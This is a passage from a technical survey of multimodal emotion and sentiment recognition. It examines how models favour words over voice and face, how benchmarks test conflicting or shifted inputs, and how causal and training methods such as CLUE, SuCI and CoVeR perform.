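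Human ratings show the same pattern. Three people rated the two models' answers from 1 to 10 on 100 clips from each set. MoSEAR's average was higher than Emotion-LLaMA's by 0.35 points on face-right clips, 0.77 on voice-right clips and 0.78 on agreeing clips. The gap between face-right and voice-right clips therefore grew from 0.74 points with Emotion-LLaMA to 1.16 with MoSEAR.

### Adding text as a separate modality

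Unlike CA-MER, *EmoMM*, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, has a separate label for the words, and its labels come from people. It contains 2,000 clips from CH-SIMS v2.0, which already had unimodal labels, and 2,000 from CMU-MOSI. Five annotators labeled the CMU-MOSI clips. They judged all the transcripts, then all the soundtracks, then all the muted videos, so that their impression of a clip's words would be less fresh when they judged the voice. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.54.

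Sun and colleagues ran models on every combination of modalities and used Shapley values to measure how much each modality contributed to accuracy. The three modalities contributed about equally when they agreed. On conflicting clips, video's share fell from 33.3% to 20.8%, which the researchers call "video contribution collapse". Part of this fall could be justified, because the face labels in CMU-MOSI match the overall labels least well, so a good model should give the face less weight there.

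Another measure deals with this better. Sun and colleagues tested the model on clips in which exactly one of the three modalities contradicted the correct sentiment. The model was right on 85.7% of clips when the text was correct and 70.6% when the video was correct, with audio in between. These groups overlap because two modalities are correct in every clip. If each modality were wrong equally often, the 15-point difference would mean that accuracy was about 30 points lower when the text was wrong than when the video was wrong.

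The clearest figures come from clips with one modality removed, leaving one correct modality and one misleading one. The model was right 80.6% of the time when the text was correct and 57.8% when the video was correct.

Sun and colleagues also blame the number of video tokens, but they measure attention differently. They divide each modality's total attention by its number of tokens, which lowers video's score because video has many tokens. If video has 2,000 tokens and audio has 100, and both receive the same total attention, video scores one twentieth as high as audio. A low video score is therefore weak evidence that a model neglects video.

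Their masking experiment is more persuasive. They used software to find the person in each frame and masked the background tokens, which left video with roughly as many tokens as audio. Adding video to text and audio had made predictions on conflicting clips worse, but after masking it made them better. Masking removes distracting scenery as well as tokens, so either change could explain the improvement. Still, the result is consistent with the CA-MER experiment, which added audio tokens instead of removing video tokens and also led the model to make better use of the face.

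### Steering a model when it detects conflict

To correct the imbalance, Sun and colleagues developed CHASE, which adds a small router network to a frozen language model. From the 13th layer onwards, the router estimates the probability p that the modalities conflict and how far to trust each one. It learns to make both estimates from the unimodal labels in EmoMM.

If p is above 0.7, CHASE adjusts the four heads in that layer whose attention differs most from the router's trust weights. For each modality, the new target is

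(1 − ηp) × current preference + ηp × trust weight

with η set to 0.6. Suppose a head's preferences are 0.60 for text, 0.30 for audio and 0.10 for video, the trust weights are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45, and p is 0.8. The targets become 0.36, 0.37 and 0.27. CHASE then changes the attention scores in the direction of these targets. It also directs more attention to the video tokens that most affect the answer.

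CHASE raised the accuracy of two 2025 models on conflicting clips, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 46.5% to 51.3% and VITA-1.5 from 47.8% to 53.0%. The gains were slightly larger when a modality was missing and about one percentage point when all the modalities agreed. On clips where they agreed, Qwen's F1 averaged over the five sentiment levels fell from 44.3 to 39.6, so it must have become worse at recognising some of the levels.

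Random steering lowered Qwen's accuracy on conflicting clips to 45.6%, which shows that the router learned something useful. But because it trained on other clips from the same two collections, it may have learned which modality is usually right in each collection rather than how to judge individual clips. Comparing the router with one fixed set of trust weights per collection would test this. CHASE needs access to a model's internal states, so outside developers can't apply it to Gemini 3 Pro, a late-2025 model that did better than both steered models on these clips.

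### Sentences whose words and tone disagree

Speech contains both words and tone, and the two can conflict even when a model receives only sound. *Evaluating Emotion Recognition in Spoken Language Models on Emotionally Incongruent Speech* (Corrêa, Lima and colleagues, 2025) created such conflicts with synthetic voices. GPT-4.5 wrote 104 sentences with angry, happy, sad or neutral content. Three speech synthesisers then produced 1,248 clips by reading each sentence in four tones copied from emotional recordings.

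The researchers told four models from 2024 and 2025 to judge only the tone and ignore the words. When a sentence named an emotion ("I'm so happy…"), the models gave that emotion 80–100% of the time and the emotion in the voice 25–29% of the time. A model that always followed the words would score 25% on tone, because words and tone match in a quarter of the clips. Guessing among the four options would also score about 25%. Over the whole test, the models' answers had an association of 0.65 with the words and 0.08 with the tone, on a scale from 0 to 1.

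Some of this reflects a failure to recognise tone rather than a preference for words. When the sentences were neutral, the models still identified the tone only 21–41% of the time. Two of them usually answered "neutral", so the words may have misled them again, but the other two rarely did and were no more accurate. The task was also hard for people, who identified 39–62% of the synthetic tones, depending on the synthesiser, and 71% of those in real recordings.

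*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* tested models on recordings of people reading neutral sentences with acted emotions. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B identified the emotion 34.0% of the time from the sound alone, but only 19.8% when it also received the transcript. The sound already contained the words, so adding them as text must have given them extra influence. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with the transcript, from 34.9% to 41.7%.

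The benchmark's mismatched clips, which are sarcastic lines from MUStARD++, are harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.6% with sound and transcript, compared with 39.0% for a baseline that always gives the most common emotion. No other model beat that baseline by more than 0.1 points. When the models received sound, their answers clustered on "ridicule" and "frustration", whereas with text alone they clustered on emotions such as happiness and surprise. Slight differences between the text and sound prompts may have contributed, but the shift suggests that the models did more than transcribe. They seem to have detected the sarcasm but been unable to identify the emotion behind it.

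Chen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge*, asked models to identify both the emotion in a voice and the sentiment of the words. Their dataset, CREMA-ASIS, combines the voices of 91 actors with sentences from Reddit in 77,559 synthetic clips. Audio Flamingo 3, the best of four models, got both answers right on 32.0% of the test clips. It did so on 44% of clips with an angry voice and positive words, but only 2% of clips with a sad voice and positive words.

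To find out where the models lose information about tone, Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of three of them. At the audio encoder, the classifiers identified the emotion in the voice about 75% of the time. At the last layer of the language model, they were right about 67% of the time for two models and 59% for Qwen2-Audio. The models' own answers about the voice were right only 36–43% of the time. The models therefore lose some information about tone during processing, but they also keep a good deal that they don't use. The comparison somewhat favors the classifiers, since they were trained on these clips and the models were not.

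*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that the failure is not one of perception. Six audio models followed the text on an average of 78% of conflicting items, and on 86% when sarcasm was excluded. In the model that followed text most, a simple classifier could still identify the speaker almost perfectly from the input to the language model. This is good evidence that information about who is speaking reaches the language model, but it doesn't establish that emotional tone survives equally well, and the figures from Chen and colleagues suggest that it does not.

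Training on CREMA-ASIS raised the accuracy of voice answers to 75–78%. The benefit was much smaller on human recordings from other datasets, where one model gained 5.5 points, another gained 1.3 and the third lost 3.5. Human listeners recognised the intended emotion in only 64.6% of a sample of CREMA-ASIS clips, so the trained models may partly have learned traces of the synthesiser that people don't notice. *On the Emotion Understanding of Synthesized Speech* (Ge, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that emotion recognisers do not generalise to synthetic speech. Results from synthetic clips may therefore overstate how badly a model does with real voices.

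### Voice systems from 2026

Most of these results concern models from 2024 and 2025. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested four newer commercial voice systems: OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. According to the abstract, as quoted in Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* (2026), all four acted on callers' words rather than their tone of voice. They ended calls with crying callers who insisted nothing was wrong, approved wire transfers that callers authorised in frightened voices, and enrolled people whose agreement was plainly sarcastic.

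These failures to act may not be failures to recognise. A system could detect crying and still end the call because the caller asked it to. A developer would fix that by changing the instructions, but a system that can't detect crying needs different training.

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) helps to separate the two by comparing 28 systems with a pipeline that transcribes each call and decides from the text. On items where the voice should change the decision, the median system scored 0.34, the same as the pipeline. Of the 23 systems that could be compared with their own transcripts, 11 used information from the voice as well as the words, almost entirely on items that stated the rule to apply. The 11 included only one of the seven commercial real-time agents in this comparison, a version of Gemini 2.5. So some systems can use the voice, but they seldom do unless they are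 given a rule for it.

The pattern extends beyond emotion. *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* tested models on ten tasks, using 2,000 synthetic clips in which the words contradict the voice, and the models tended to follow the words. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) calls this "textual dominance" and treats it as a central failure of such models.

### When one modality misleads the rest

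In *When One Modality Sabotages the Others*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked at individual errors instead of average preferences. They gave a language model the transcript, a description of the voice and a description of the face separately, then all three together. Each time, the model listed possible emotions with a confidence from 1 to 100. They added up the confidence for each emotion to get the final answer.

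A modality is a potential saboteur if it gives a wrong answer with high confidence, and a successful one if the model's final answer is the same wrong answer. Success doesn't prove that the modality caused the error, because other modalities may have supported the same answer. With GPT-5-nano, a small 2025 model, audio was the main saboteur on the three datasets tested, and text contributed most to correct answers.

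"Audio" here was a written description of pitch, loudness, pace and voice quality. Another model, Qwen-Audio, wrote it and was told to leave out the spoken words. A confident error could therefore come from a poor description, GPT-5-nano's misreading of it, or a misleading voice.

The method is more useful for finding errors than for preventing them. Adding up the separate answers, instead of using a single answer from all the inputs, raised GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 27% to 36% on MELD but lowered it from 38% to 33% on MER2023. Zhang and colleagues also asked the model to rate the quality of each input and weighted the answers accordingly. For GPT-5-nano, this did not change accuracy on MER2023 and lowered it by five points on IEMOCAP and eight on MELD.

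### What "audio" contains

The studies disagree less once their inputs are set side by side.

| Study | What "audio" contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues (CA-MER) | Soundtrack with words | Audio ahead of video |
| *EmoMM* | Soundtrack with words, plus a separate transcript | Text ahead of audio, audio ahead of video |
| Corrêa and colleagues | One recording, with separate labels for words and tone | Words far ahead of tone |
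| Zhang and colleagues | Description of the voice without the words | Text most helpful, audio most misleading |

In CA-MER, the model that labelled the audio was prompted about tone and speaking speed, but it could also use the speaker's words. The voice-right clips therefore probably include many in which the words were right too, and the preference for audio may partly reflect a preference for words. *EmoMM* has a similar limitation because removing the transcript leaves the words in the soundtrack, so its figures probably attribute some of the effect of text to audio.

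The evidence therefore suggests that words influence models more than tone does, and that a soundtrack with words influences them more than a face does. It doesn't show whether models rely more on tone or face when the words are neutral. Spliced clips with neutral words, like those in UMEME, could test this. They would also allow a comparison with people, who relied more on the face when judging how positive a speaker was.

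Token counts can't explain all of this. In the synthetic speech tests, the same audio tokens carry both words and tone, so neither has more tokens, yet the models still follow the words. A more likely cause is that most of these systems start from language models trained only on text, then train on recordings in which the words are usually enough to give the right answer. Chen and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their models improved sharply after training on clips whose words were a poor guide to the tone.

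## Testing and training for data whose correlations change

A classifier can fail on new data even when the modalities in each clip agree, because the relation between a feature and the label can change. Suppose most people who say "movie" in the training clips are complaining about one. A classifier may associate the word with negative opinions, then misclassify clips of people discussing a movie they enjoyed. The label's relation to a speaker's habits or the setting of a recording can change in the same way.

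### Building a test set around words

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Out-of-distribution Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that the word "movie" appears more often in negative clips than in positive ones in CMU-MOSEI. They built the first shifted test sets for multimodal sentiment analysis to measure how much such associations matter.

Their procedure randomly divides a dataset into two parts and calculates how the clips containing each word are spread over the sentiment labels in each part. It then repeatedly swaps clips between the parts, favouring swaps that bring the differences between the two spreads closer to a preset target. It also accepts some swaps that move away from the target so that the search doesn't get stuck, a technique called simulated annealing. The published acceptance rule has a reversed sign and would accept every swap, so a reimplementation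 needs to correct the sign. One part supplies the training, validation and ordinary test clips, and the other becomes the shifted test set. For CMU-MOSI, this gave 59 training videos, 10 validation videos and 12 videos in each test set.

On CMU-MOSEI, the accuracy of a text-only model fell from 80.3% on the ordinary test set to 65.5% on the shifted one, while three fusion models fell from 82–84% to about 75%. The text-only model was still right about two-thirds of the time, so the shifted set does not simply reverse the correlations in the training data.

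Zhong, Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition under Missing Modalities and Distribution Shifts*, found faults in these datasets, including some transcripts that contain words from the previous or next clip. The CMU-MOSI test set has only 400 clips, so at 80% accuracy the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus four percentage points. The interval should be wider if a model tends to get all of one speaker's clips right or all of them wrong. Zhong and colleagues re-split both datasets, with test sets about as large as the usual ones.

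### Other datasets and new speakers

Testing on a different dataset is simpler because nobody has to decide which correlations should change. In *Debiased Multimodal Understanding for Human Language Sequences*, Xu, Yang and colleagues trained five fusion models on CMU-MOSI and tested them on CMU-MOSEI, then did the reverse. On average, accuracy was 4.6 points lower on CMU-MOSEI and 1.8 points lower on CMU-MOSI than when the models were trained and tested on the same dataset. Part of the larger drop is probably due to having less training data, since CMU-MOSI has 1,284 training clips and CMU-MOSEI has 16,326.

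In a cross-dataset test, topics, speakers and recording conditions all change at once, so a developer can't tell which change caused a drop in performance. The test can also be too easy if the datasets are similar. Both of these collections consist mainly of YouTube videos of people talking to a camera, and their raters used the same scale.

Unseen-speaker tests, like those on Chandler, House and Sheldon, draw their training and test data from the same dataset. The usual CMU-MOSI test set is already close to an unseen-speaker test, because all the clips from a video are in the same split and the 93 videos feature 89 speakers. CMU-MOSEI has far more videos than speakers, so dividing it by video can leave the same person in both training and test. To measure performance on new speakers in CMU-MOSEI, developers have to divide the data by speaker.

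### Subtracting what the text alone would predict

CLUE, the method that Sun and colleagues tested on their shifted sets, is based on a causal graph, a diagram of assumed causes and effects. In this graph, text affects the prediction by two routes. The direct route carries associations such as the one between "movie" and complaints. The indirect route passes through a representation that combines the words with the voice and face. Sun and colleagues assume that an excited tone and a smile will guide this representation towards informative words such as "great". CLUE is designed to remove the direct effect and keep the indirect one.

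It trains a text-only model alongside an ordinary fusion model. For each label, the final score is

score = log σ(s_text + s_fusion) − τ log σ(s_text + c)

where s_text and s_fusion are the two models' scores, σ is the logistic function, which converts a score into a number between 0 and 1, and c is a learned constant that replaces the fusion model's score. The first term is the full prediction. The second estimates what the system would predict if only the direct effect of the text existed, and τ determines how much of it to subtract.

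Here is an invented case with c = 0 and τ = 1, in which the speaker praises a movie.

| Label | s_text | s_fusion | Full prediction | Text alone | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0 | 1 | −0.31 | −0.69 | 0.38 |
| Negative | 2 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.00 |

The full prediction is negative because −0.13 is higher than −0.31. The subtraction makes the prediction positive, but it would stay negative if τ were below about 0.33.

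The calculation would be the same if the speaker had said "terrible" with a polite smile and the text model had given the same scores, but the subtraction would then replace a correct answer with a wrong one. CLUE cannot distinguish a spurious association from good evidence in the words, so it relies on the assumption that the direct effect is mostly spurious. The fusion model can also learn the "movie" association, because it receives the words too.

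The table shows accuracy at separating negative clips from all others, with and without CLUE.

| Model | MOSEI, ordinary | MOSEI, shifted | MOSI, ordinary | MOSI, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAG-BERT | 82.8% | 74.6% | 83.9% | 75.6% |
| MAG-BERT with CLUE | 84.6% | 78.3% | 84.4% | 77.3% |
| MISA | 82.2% | 74.5% | 83.5% | 75.9% |
| MISA with CLUE | 84.5% | 77.2% | 84.1% | 78.3% |
| Self-MM | 83.7% | 74.7% | 84.1% | 76.7% |
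| Self-MM with CLUE | 84.5% | 77.8% | 84.3% | 78.8% |

CLUE recovers roughly a third to a half of the accuracy lost on the shifted CMU-MOSEI set. But Sun and colleagues used the subtraction only on the shifted sets and the full prediction on the ordinary ones, so anyone deploying CLUE this way would have to know which kind of data was coming in. It is also unclear how they chose τ, because they tuned their settings on ordinary validation clips using the fusion model's output, which does not depend on τ.

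### Averaging over speakers

SuCI, from Xu and colleagues, treats the speaker as a confounder, something that influences both the input and the label and so creates a misleading association between them. An ordinary classifier estimates

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z | X)

where X is the clip, Y is the label and the sum runs over speakers z. The weight P(z | X) is large for speakers who often produce clips like this one. The adjusted version gives each speaker a weight that does not depend on the clip:

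P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) P(z)

Suppose Ana and Ben supply equal numbers of training clips. When Ana grimaces, her clips are negative 90% of the time. Ben grimaces out of habit, so his clips with a grimace are negative only 30% of the time. If 80% of all grimaces are Ana's, the ordinary estimate for a grimace is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% negative. The adjusted estimate weights the two speakers equally, because they supply equal numbers of clips, and gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60%. This is a better guess for a new speaker if new speakers are as likely to resemble Ben as Ana.

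SuCI approximates the sum inside a neural network. It learns features that identify the speaker but not the sentiment, averages them into one profile per speaker, and adds a weighted combination of all the profiles to the fusion model's representation. As in the formula, the weights depend partly on how many clips each speaker contributed. They also depend on the clip being classified, which the adjustment is supposed to prevent. When Xu and colleagues removed this dependence, the accuracy of MISA with SuCI on CMU-MOSI fell from 83.3% to 82.7%. MISA alone reached 81.8%, so the version closer to the theory kept more than half of the gain.

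Across the five models, SuCI raised accuracy by about one point on the ordinary test set of each dataset. In the cross-dataset tests, it raised accuracy by 1.2 points on CMU-MOSI and 2.0 on CMU-MOSEI. The larger gain on CMU-MOSEI, where models trained on only 89 people's videos face many new speakers, fits the explanation that SuCI reduces reliance on individual habits. The datasets record SuCI's confounder, whereas the methods below have to infer the shortcut.

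### Separating causal features from shortcuts

*Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents MMCI, which connects words, sounds and video frames in a graph. MMCI gives each connection two weights that add up to 1, one for a "causal" version of the graph and one for a "shortcut" version. *Towards Minimal Causal Representations for Human Multimodal Language Understanding* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMIB, which fuses the modalities into one vector, then multiplies each element by a learned number between 0 and 1 to get the causal part and assigns the rest to the shortcut part.

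Both methods train the two parts in much the same way. The causal part has to predict the label, while the shortcut part has to be uninformative enough that a classifier using it alone would give a uniform prediction or its equivalent. The model then adds the shortcut part of one clip to the causal part of another and learns to predict the label of the clip that supplied the causal part. Both papers call this backdoor adjustment, which is also the name of the speaker formula above.

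This training does not identify causes. If laughter follows sarcastic lines in the training clips, it helps predict the label, so the first objective rewards putting it in the causal part and the second penalises leaving it in the shortcut part. Swapping the shortcut parts between clips does not correct the mistake, because the laughter is no longer in them. The results of both papers fit this criticism, since removing the objective that makes the shortcut part uninformative had little effect. Both papers attribute this to the shortcut part already containing little information about the label, whereas a real shortcut would contain a lot.

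CaMIB also pulls the causal part towards what the paper calls an instrumental variable. In statistics, an instrument is a source of variation that affects the suspected cause, is unrelated to the confounders, and affects the outcome only through that cause. A typical example is a lottery that assigns people to a treatment. CaMIB computes its version from the same words, sounds and images as the rest of the model, so any shortcut in the clip can enter it too.

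Researchers could test whether laughter causes raters to call a line sarcastic by adding or removing the laughter and collecting new ratings. The causal methods use only the original clips and labels, so their conclusions depend on the causal graphs they assume. In those graphs, a clip's content determines its label, which is reasonable when the label records what observers perceived. If the label instead records what the speaker felt, the arrow should point from the label to the content, because the feeling produced the words and the expression.

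### Using noise to imitate new environments

Data from several environments can provide evidence that a single dataset can't. If laughter predicts sarcasm in a sitcom with a studio audience but not in one without, a model can learn that the relation is unstable. CmIR, from Mai and Han (2026), in *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning*, builds on this idea. It splits each modality's features into an invariant part, Z, and a spurious part, and aims for

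P(Y | Z, environment 1) = P(Y | Z, environment 2)

for every pair of environments. Only the invariant parts contribute to the prediction. Other training objectives discourage overlap between the two parts and require that together they can reconstruct the original features.

The datasets have no environment labels, so CmIR creates artificial environments by adding random noise of different strengths to the features. It then penalises differences between the invariant parts at different noise levels. But noise doesn't change how laughter relates to sarcasm, so CmIR can treat laughter as invariant if it remains detectable at every noise level. Mai and Han acknowledge that noise may not capture the complexity of real shifts.

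Their proof that invariant features give a lower worst-case error doesn't fill this gap, since it assumes that the relation between those features and the label is the same in every possible environment, including the test environment. The stated result is also too strong, because a model given the full input could compute the same invariant features and do equally well.

Training on noisy data seems to help models handle noise. When all modalities were noisy in both training and test data, CmIR averaged 87.0% accuracy on CMU-MOSI, compared with 85.7% for the best alternative. When the test data had types of noise that were absent from training, CmIR's lead shrank from 1.3 percentage points to 0.5 (86.7% against 86.2%).

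### How much of the gain is causal

The next table compares each method with ITHP, a fusion model without a causal component, as tested in the same paper. The figures are for classifying CMU-MOSI clips as positive or negative. Sun and colleagues built the shifted set.

| Method | Ordinary | Shifted | ITHP, ordinary | ITHP, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMCI | 89.3% | 83.3% | 88.2% | 81.2% |
| CaMIB | 89.8% | 84.4% | 88.2% | 81.2% |
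| CmIR | 89.6% | 84.4% | 88.5% | 81.3% |

All three methods also beat ITHP on ordinary clips, where shortcuts still work. Removing shortcuts shouldn't help much there and could lower accuracy, so some of the improvement probably comes from better modelling in general. Their lead over ITHP is only 1.0 to 2.0 points larger on the shifted set, which is at most eight clips in a test set of 400.

The text encoder also matters. ITHP scored higher on the shifted set than CLUE's best result of 79.9%, although CLUE was designed for this test and ITHP was not. ITHP, MMCI and CaMIB all use DeBERTa, a newer language model than the BERT encoder in CLUE's fusion models, so comparing a causal method with CLUE partly compares their encoders.

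Zhong and colleagues provide the most useful check because they tested older causal methods on their new data split. CLUE scored 73.7% on the shifted CMU-MOSI set and 73.0% on the shifted CMU-MOSEI set. Of the seven fusion models without a causal component, five beat CLUE on CMU-MOSI and four beat it on CMU-MOSEI. GEAR, a later method from Sun and colleagues that gives less weight to biased clips, beat only one of the seven on each dataset. The comparison may be unfair to CLUE, since Zhong and colleagues ran it with an alignment step that they describe as unstable.

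Zhong and colleagues' own method, CIDer, scored highest on both sets, with 78.1% and 78.7%. It also uses subtraction, but it masks most of the transcript instead of training a separate text model. The mask leaves only those of the dataset's 100 most frequent words that are unevenly spread across the labels. CIDer predicts a label from these words and subtracts that prediction from the full one. When they added their causal module to two other fusion models, accuracy on the shifted CMU-MOSI set rose by 2.4 and 3.7 points. This is better evidence for the module than CIDer's overall score, because the rest of each model stayed the same.

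CLUE and CIDer both correct for associations between words and labels, and their developers tested them on data in which those associations had changed. This is a fair test of whether the methods work as designed, but it provides no evidence about shortcuts in the face, the voice or the background. In visual question answering, Teney and colleagues showed how far a method can exploit knowledge of the test set's construction, even without using the images. A stronger test would include several kinds of shift, and the researchers would fix every setting, including τ, before seeing data from any of them.

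### Altering one modality

Another way to test a classifier is to change only one of its inputs. *Robustness of Fusion-based Multimodal Classifiers to Cross-Modal Content Dilutions* (Verma et al., 2022) tested classifiers that combine a picture and a text by adding generated sentences to the text. The sentences suited the topic and should not have changed the label, but the classifiers became much less accurate. A sentiment classifier might have the same problem with a person who rambles before giving an opinion.

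An attacker can also search for the change to one modality that does the most damage. Suppose a classifier adds up scores of −1 for text, 1.5 for voice and 1 for face, and calls any total above zero positive. The total is 1.5, so the answer is positive. If the attacker lowers the text score to −3, the total falls to −0.5 and the answer becomes negative, even though the voice and face are unchanged. Extra modalities offer little protection unless the classifier limits the influence of each one, and the dominant modality is the obvious target.

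### Missing input and conflicting input

Tests with missing modalities are more common than tests with conflicting ones. *MissMAC-Bench* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) sets two rules: developers must not know in advance which modalities will be missing, and a single trained model must handle every combination. One part of the benchmark always removes the same modalities. Another removes them at random from each clip but always leaves at least one. For example, if each of the three modalities has a 50% chance of removal, about 14% of clips stay complete, 43% lose one modality and 43% lose two.

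The benchmark reports a model's average performance across these conditions and how much that performance varies. Low variation means little by itself, because a model that always gave the same answer would score the same in every condition.

A model can do well on all of these tests and still fail when modalities conflict. For example, a classifier might use only the text when there is any, and the voice otherwise. If text alone gives the right answer on 90% of clips and voice alone on 75%, the classifier scores 90% with both inputs. It scores 90% without the voice and 75% without the text, the best possible from the remaining input. But it gets every clip with misleading words wrong, even when the voice would give the right answer.

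The fusion model in *Words Speak Louder?* had a similar fault. Training with missing inputs had taught it to use the voice and face, but not when to give them more weight than the words.

Robustness to missing input doesn't guarantee robustness to changed correlations. Zhong and colleagues removed increasing proportions of the words, sounds and video frames, from none to all, and averaged accuracy across these levels. LNLN, a model designed for incomplete and noisy input, averaged 70.4% on ordinary CMU-MOSI clips and 62.4% when the correlations changed. On CMU-MOSEI, its average fell from 77.0% to 64.3%.

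## Using disagreement between modalities in training and at prediction

A model could use disagreement between its own single-modality predictions to identify when the voice should outweigh the words. Once a system detects a disagreement, it can fuse the modalities anyway, follow one of them, or pass the clip to a person.

Most systems fuse the modalities even when they disagree, and some also use the disagreement to guide the fusion. *DynFlux* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how similar the words, voice and face are from moment to moment, then uses both the similarities and the differences to adjust the weight of each modality. It classified 86.9% of CMU-MOSI clips correctly, compared with 85.6% for the best earlier model listed in the paper. The paper gives no separate score for clips whose modalities conflict, so the whole gain could come from clips whose modalities agree.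 Training also pushes the modalities' features apart in every clip to make differences easier to measure, so a large difference doesn't necessarily mean that the modalities express contradictory sentiments.

Some disagreements have nothing to do with the speaker. *CALM-AH* (2026), a paper on recognising ambivalence and hesitancy, lists imperfect transcripts, missing faces, background noise and ordinary variation in conversation as possible causes.

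### Letting the voice or face override the words

The most direct way to use disagreement needs no extra training. Wang and colleagues run their fusion model on the full clip and on each modality alone, with placeholders for the rest. Scores range from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and 0.5 is neutral. The voice or face prediction counts as disagreeing if it is on the opposite side of neutral from the text prediction and at least τ/2 away from neutral, where τ is a margin that the developer chooses. The gated prediction is

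ỹ = ŷ + Σ w_j (ŷ_j − ŷ)

Here ŷ is the prediction from the full clip and ŷ_j is the prediction from the voice or face alone. The weight w_j is 0 for a modality that doesn't disagree, and the modalities that do disagree get equal weights that sum to 1. If neither disagrees, the final prediction is ŷ. Otherwise, it is the average of the disagreeing predictions.

Suppose the full clip scores 0.75, the text 0.80, the voice 0.30 and the face 0.45, and τ is 0.3. The voice is 0.20 from neutral, more than the required 0.15, but the face is only 0.05 away. The gated prediction is therefore 0.75 + (0.30 − 0.75) = 0.30, and the label changes from positive to negative. A text score of 0.99 would give the same result, because the rule does not depend on how confident the text prediction is.

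On CMU-MOSI, this override raised accuracy on conflict cases from 21.7% to 33.9% and lowered accuracy on agreeing cases from 94.1% to 92.5%. Reversing some answers at random would also help on conflict cases, since the model usually gets them wrong, but the same gain would have cut accuracy on agreeing cases to about 75%. The voice and face predictions therefore seem to carry some information about when to reverse an answer.

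That comparison favors the override, however, because agreeing cases are by definition clips whose voice and face point to the right answer. The published comparison leaves out the 186 clips in the CMU-MOSI test set in which the words are right but the voice or face is confidently wrong. The override gained about four of the 36 conflict cases and lost about three of the 187 agreeing ones. If it also lost just two of the 186 omitted clips, it would do more harm than good across the three groups. This is a serious risk because the model's accuracy on CMU-MOSI is only 51% from the voice alone and 52% from the face alone.

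### CoVeR: training the single-modality predictions

Wang and colleagues developed CoVeR (Counterfactual-View Reliability learning) to make single-modality predictions more reliable and to use disagreements between them during training. It changes only how the fusion model learns.

For each training clip, the model processes the full input and each available modality separately. It learns to match each single-modality prediction to that modality's unimodal label, which comes from a person or a single-modality network, as in MR-Bench-A.

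The model also learns to match the overall label, but it does this through the gated prediction. Leaving out two terms that keep the model's internal states well behaved, the loss is proportional to

L = ℓ(ỹ, y) + λ L_uni

where ℓ is the squared error, y is the overall label, L_uni is the average error on the unimodal labels and λ is a weight. If neither the voice nor the face disagrees with the text, ỹ equals ŷ and the full-clip prediction learns as usual. If one of them disagrees, its prediction replaces ŷ in the first term. Training treats the replacement as a constant, so the full-clip prediction learns nothing from the overall label of that clip. The single-modality predictions still learn from theirs.

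The loss is withheld because one set of parameters produces all the predictions. In the *Friends* line "Great, now he is waving back", the words alone should give a positive score and the full clip a negative one. Training on both targets can pull the parameters in opposite directions.

Wang and colleagues compared CoVeR, which withholds conflict cases during training, with the opposite approach of giving those cases five times the usual weight. The extra weight raised conflict accuracy on CMU-MOSI from 21.7% to 24.4% but lowered it on CH-SIMS v2 from 58.6% to 52.3%. CoVeR reached 28.3% and 59.5%, respectively. The extra weight may have done worse because the training sets contain only 55 and 148 conflict cases, few enough for a model to memorise.

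An ablation on CH-SIMS adds the two parts of CoVeR one at a time. The last column converts each accuracy into a number of clips.

| Version | Accuracy on conflict cases | Clips right, out of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion model | 38.7% | 12.0 |
| With unimodal labels | 41.3% | 12.8 |
| With unimodal labels and withheld loss (CoVeR) | 47.7% | 14.8 |

The withheld loss seems to matter more than the unimodal labels, but it contributed only two clips. The unimodal labels may have contributed nothing. The 38.7% is an average of three training runs, and the other figures are averages of five. In a separate evaluation with five runs of an earlier version, the plain fusion model also scored 41.3%.

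CoVeR's improvement varies widely between datasets. On IEMOCAP, it raised accuracy on clips with conflicting modalities from 54.0% to 67.4%, a gain of about 12 clips out of 87. On CH-SIMS v2, the gain was less than one clip out of 73.

CoVeR's gain was small on MR-Bench-H, the collection of clips with misleading words or faces. Accuracy on misleading-word clips rose from 58.8% to 61.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points across CoVeR's three runs. MMIN, a 2021 method for reconstructing missing modalities, scored 60.7% without treating conflict specially. On misleading-face clips, CoVeR scored 93.6% and the fusion model scored 93.1%.

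CoVeR looks better as a general training method. Wang and colleagues averaged its accuracy over every combination of available modalities and found it 0.8 to 3.4 percentage points higher than the fusion model's on the four sentiment datasets. Each pass through the training data takes 5.7 times as long, but prediction still takes 4 milliseconds per clip. The developer also needs unimodal labels and must know in advance which modality is dominant.

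Adding the override to a model trained with CoVeR makes prediction six times slower. On CMU-MOSI, it raised accuracy on conflict cases from 28.3% to 31.1% with no loss on agreeing ones, so better single-modality predictions did make the override safer there. On CH-SIMS v2, accuracy rose by 10.4 points on conflict cases but fell by 6.1 on agreeing ones. The harm was clearest on MR-Bench-H, where accuracy rose by 1.3 points on misleading-word clips but fell by 8.8 on misleading-face clips.

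### Choosing between fusion and a single modality

CoVeR's override always favours the voice or face over the words. DCR, a dual-path method from Yu and colleagues, instead learns which prediction to use for each clip.

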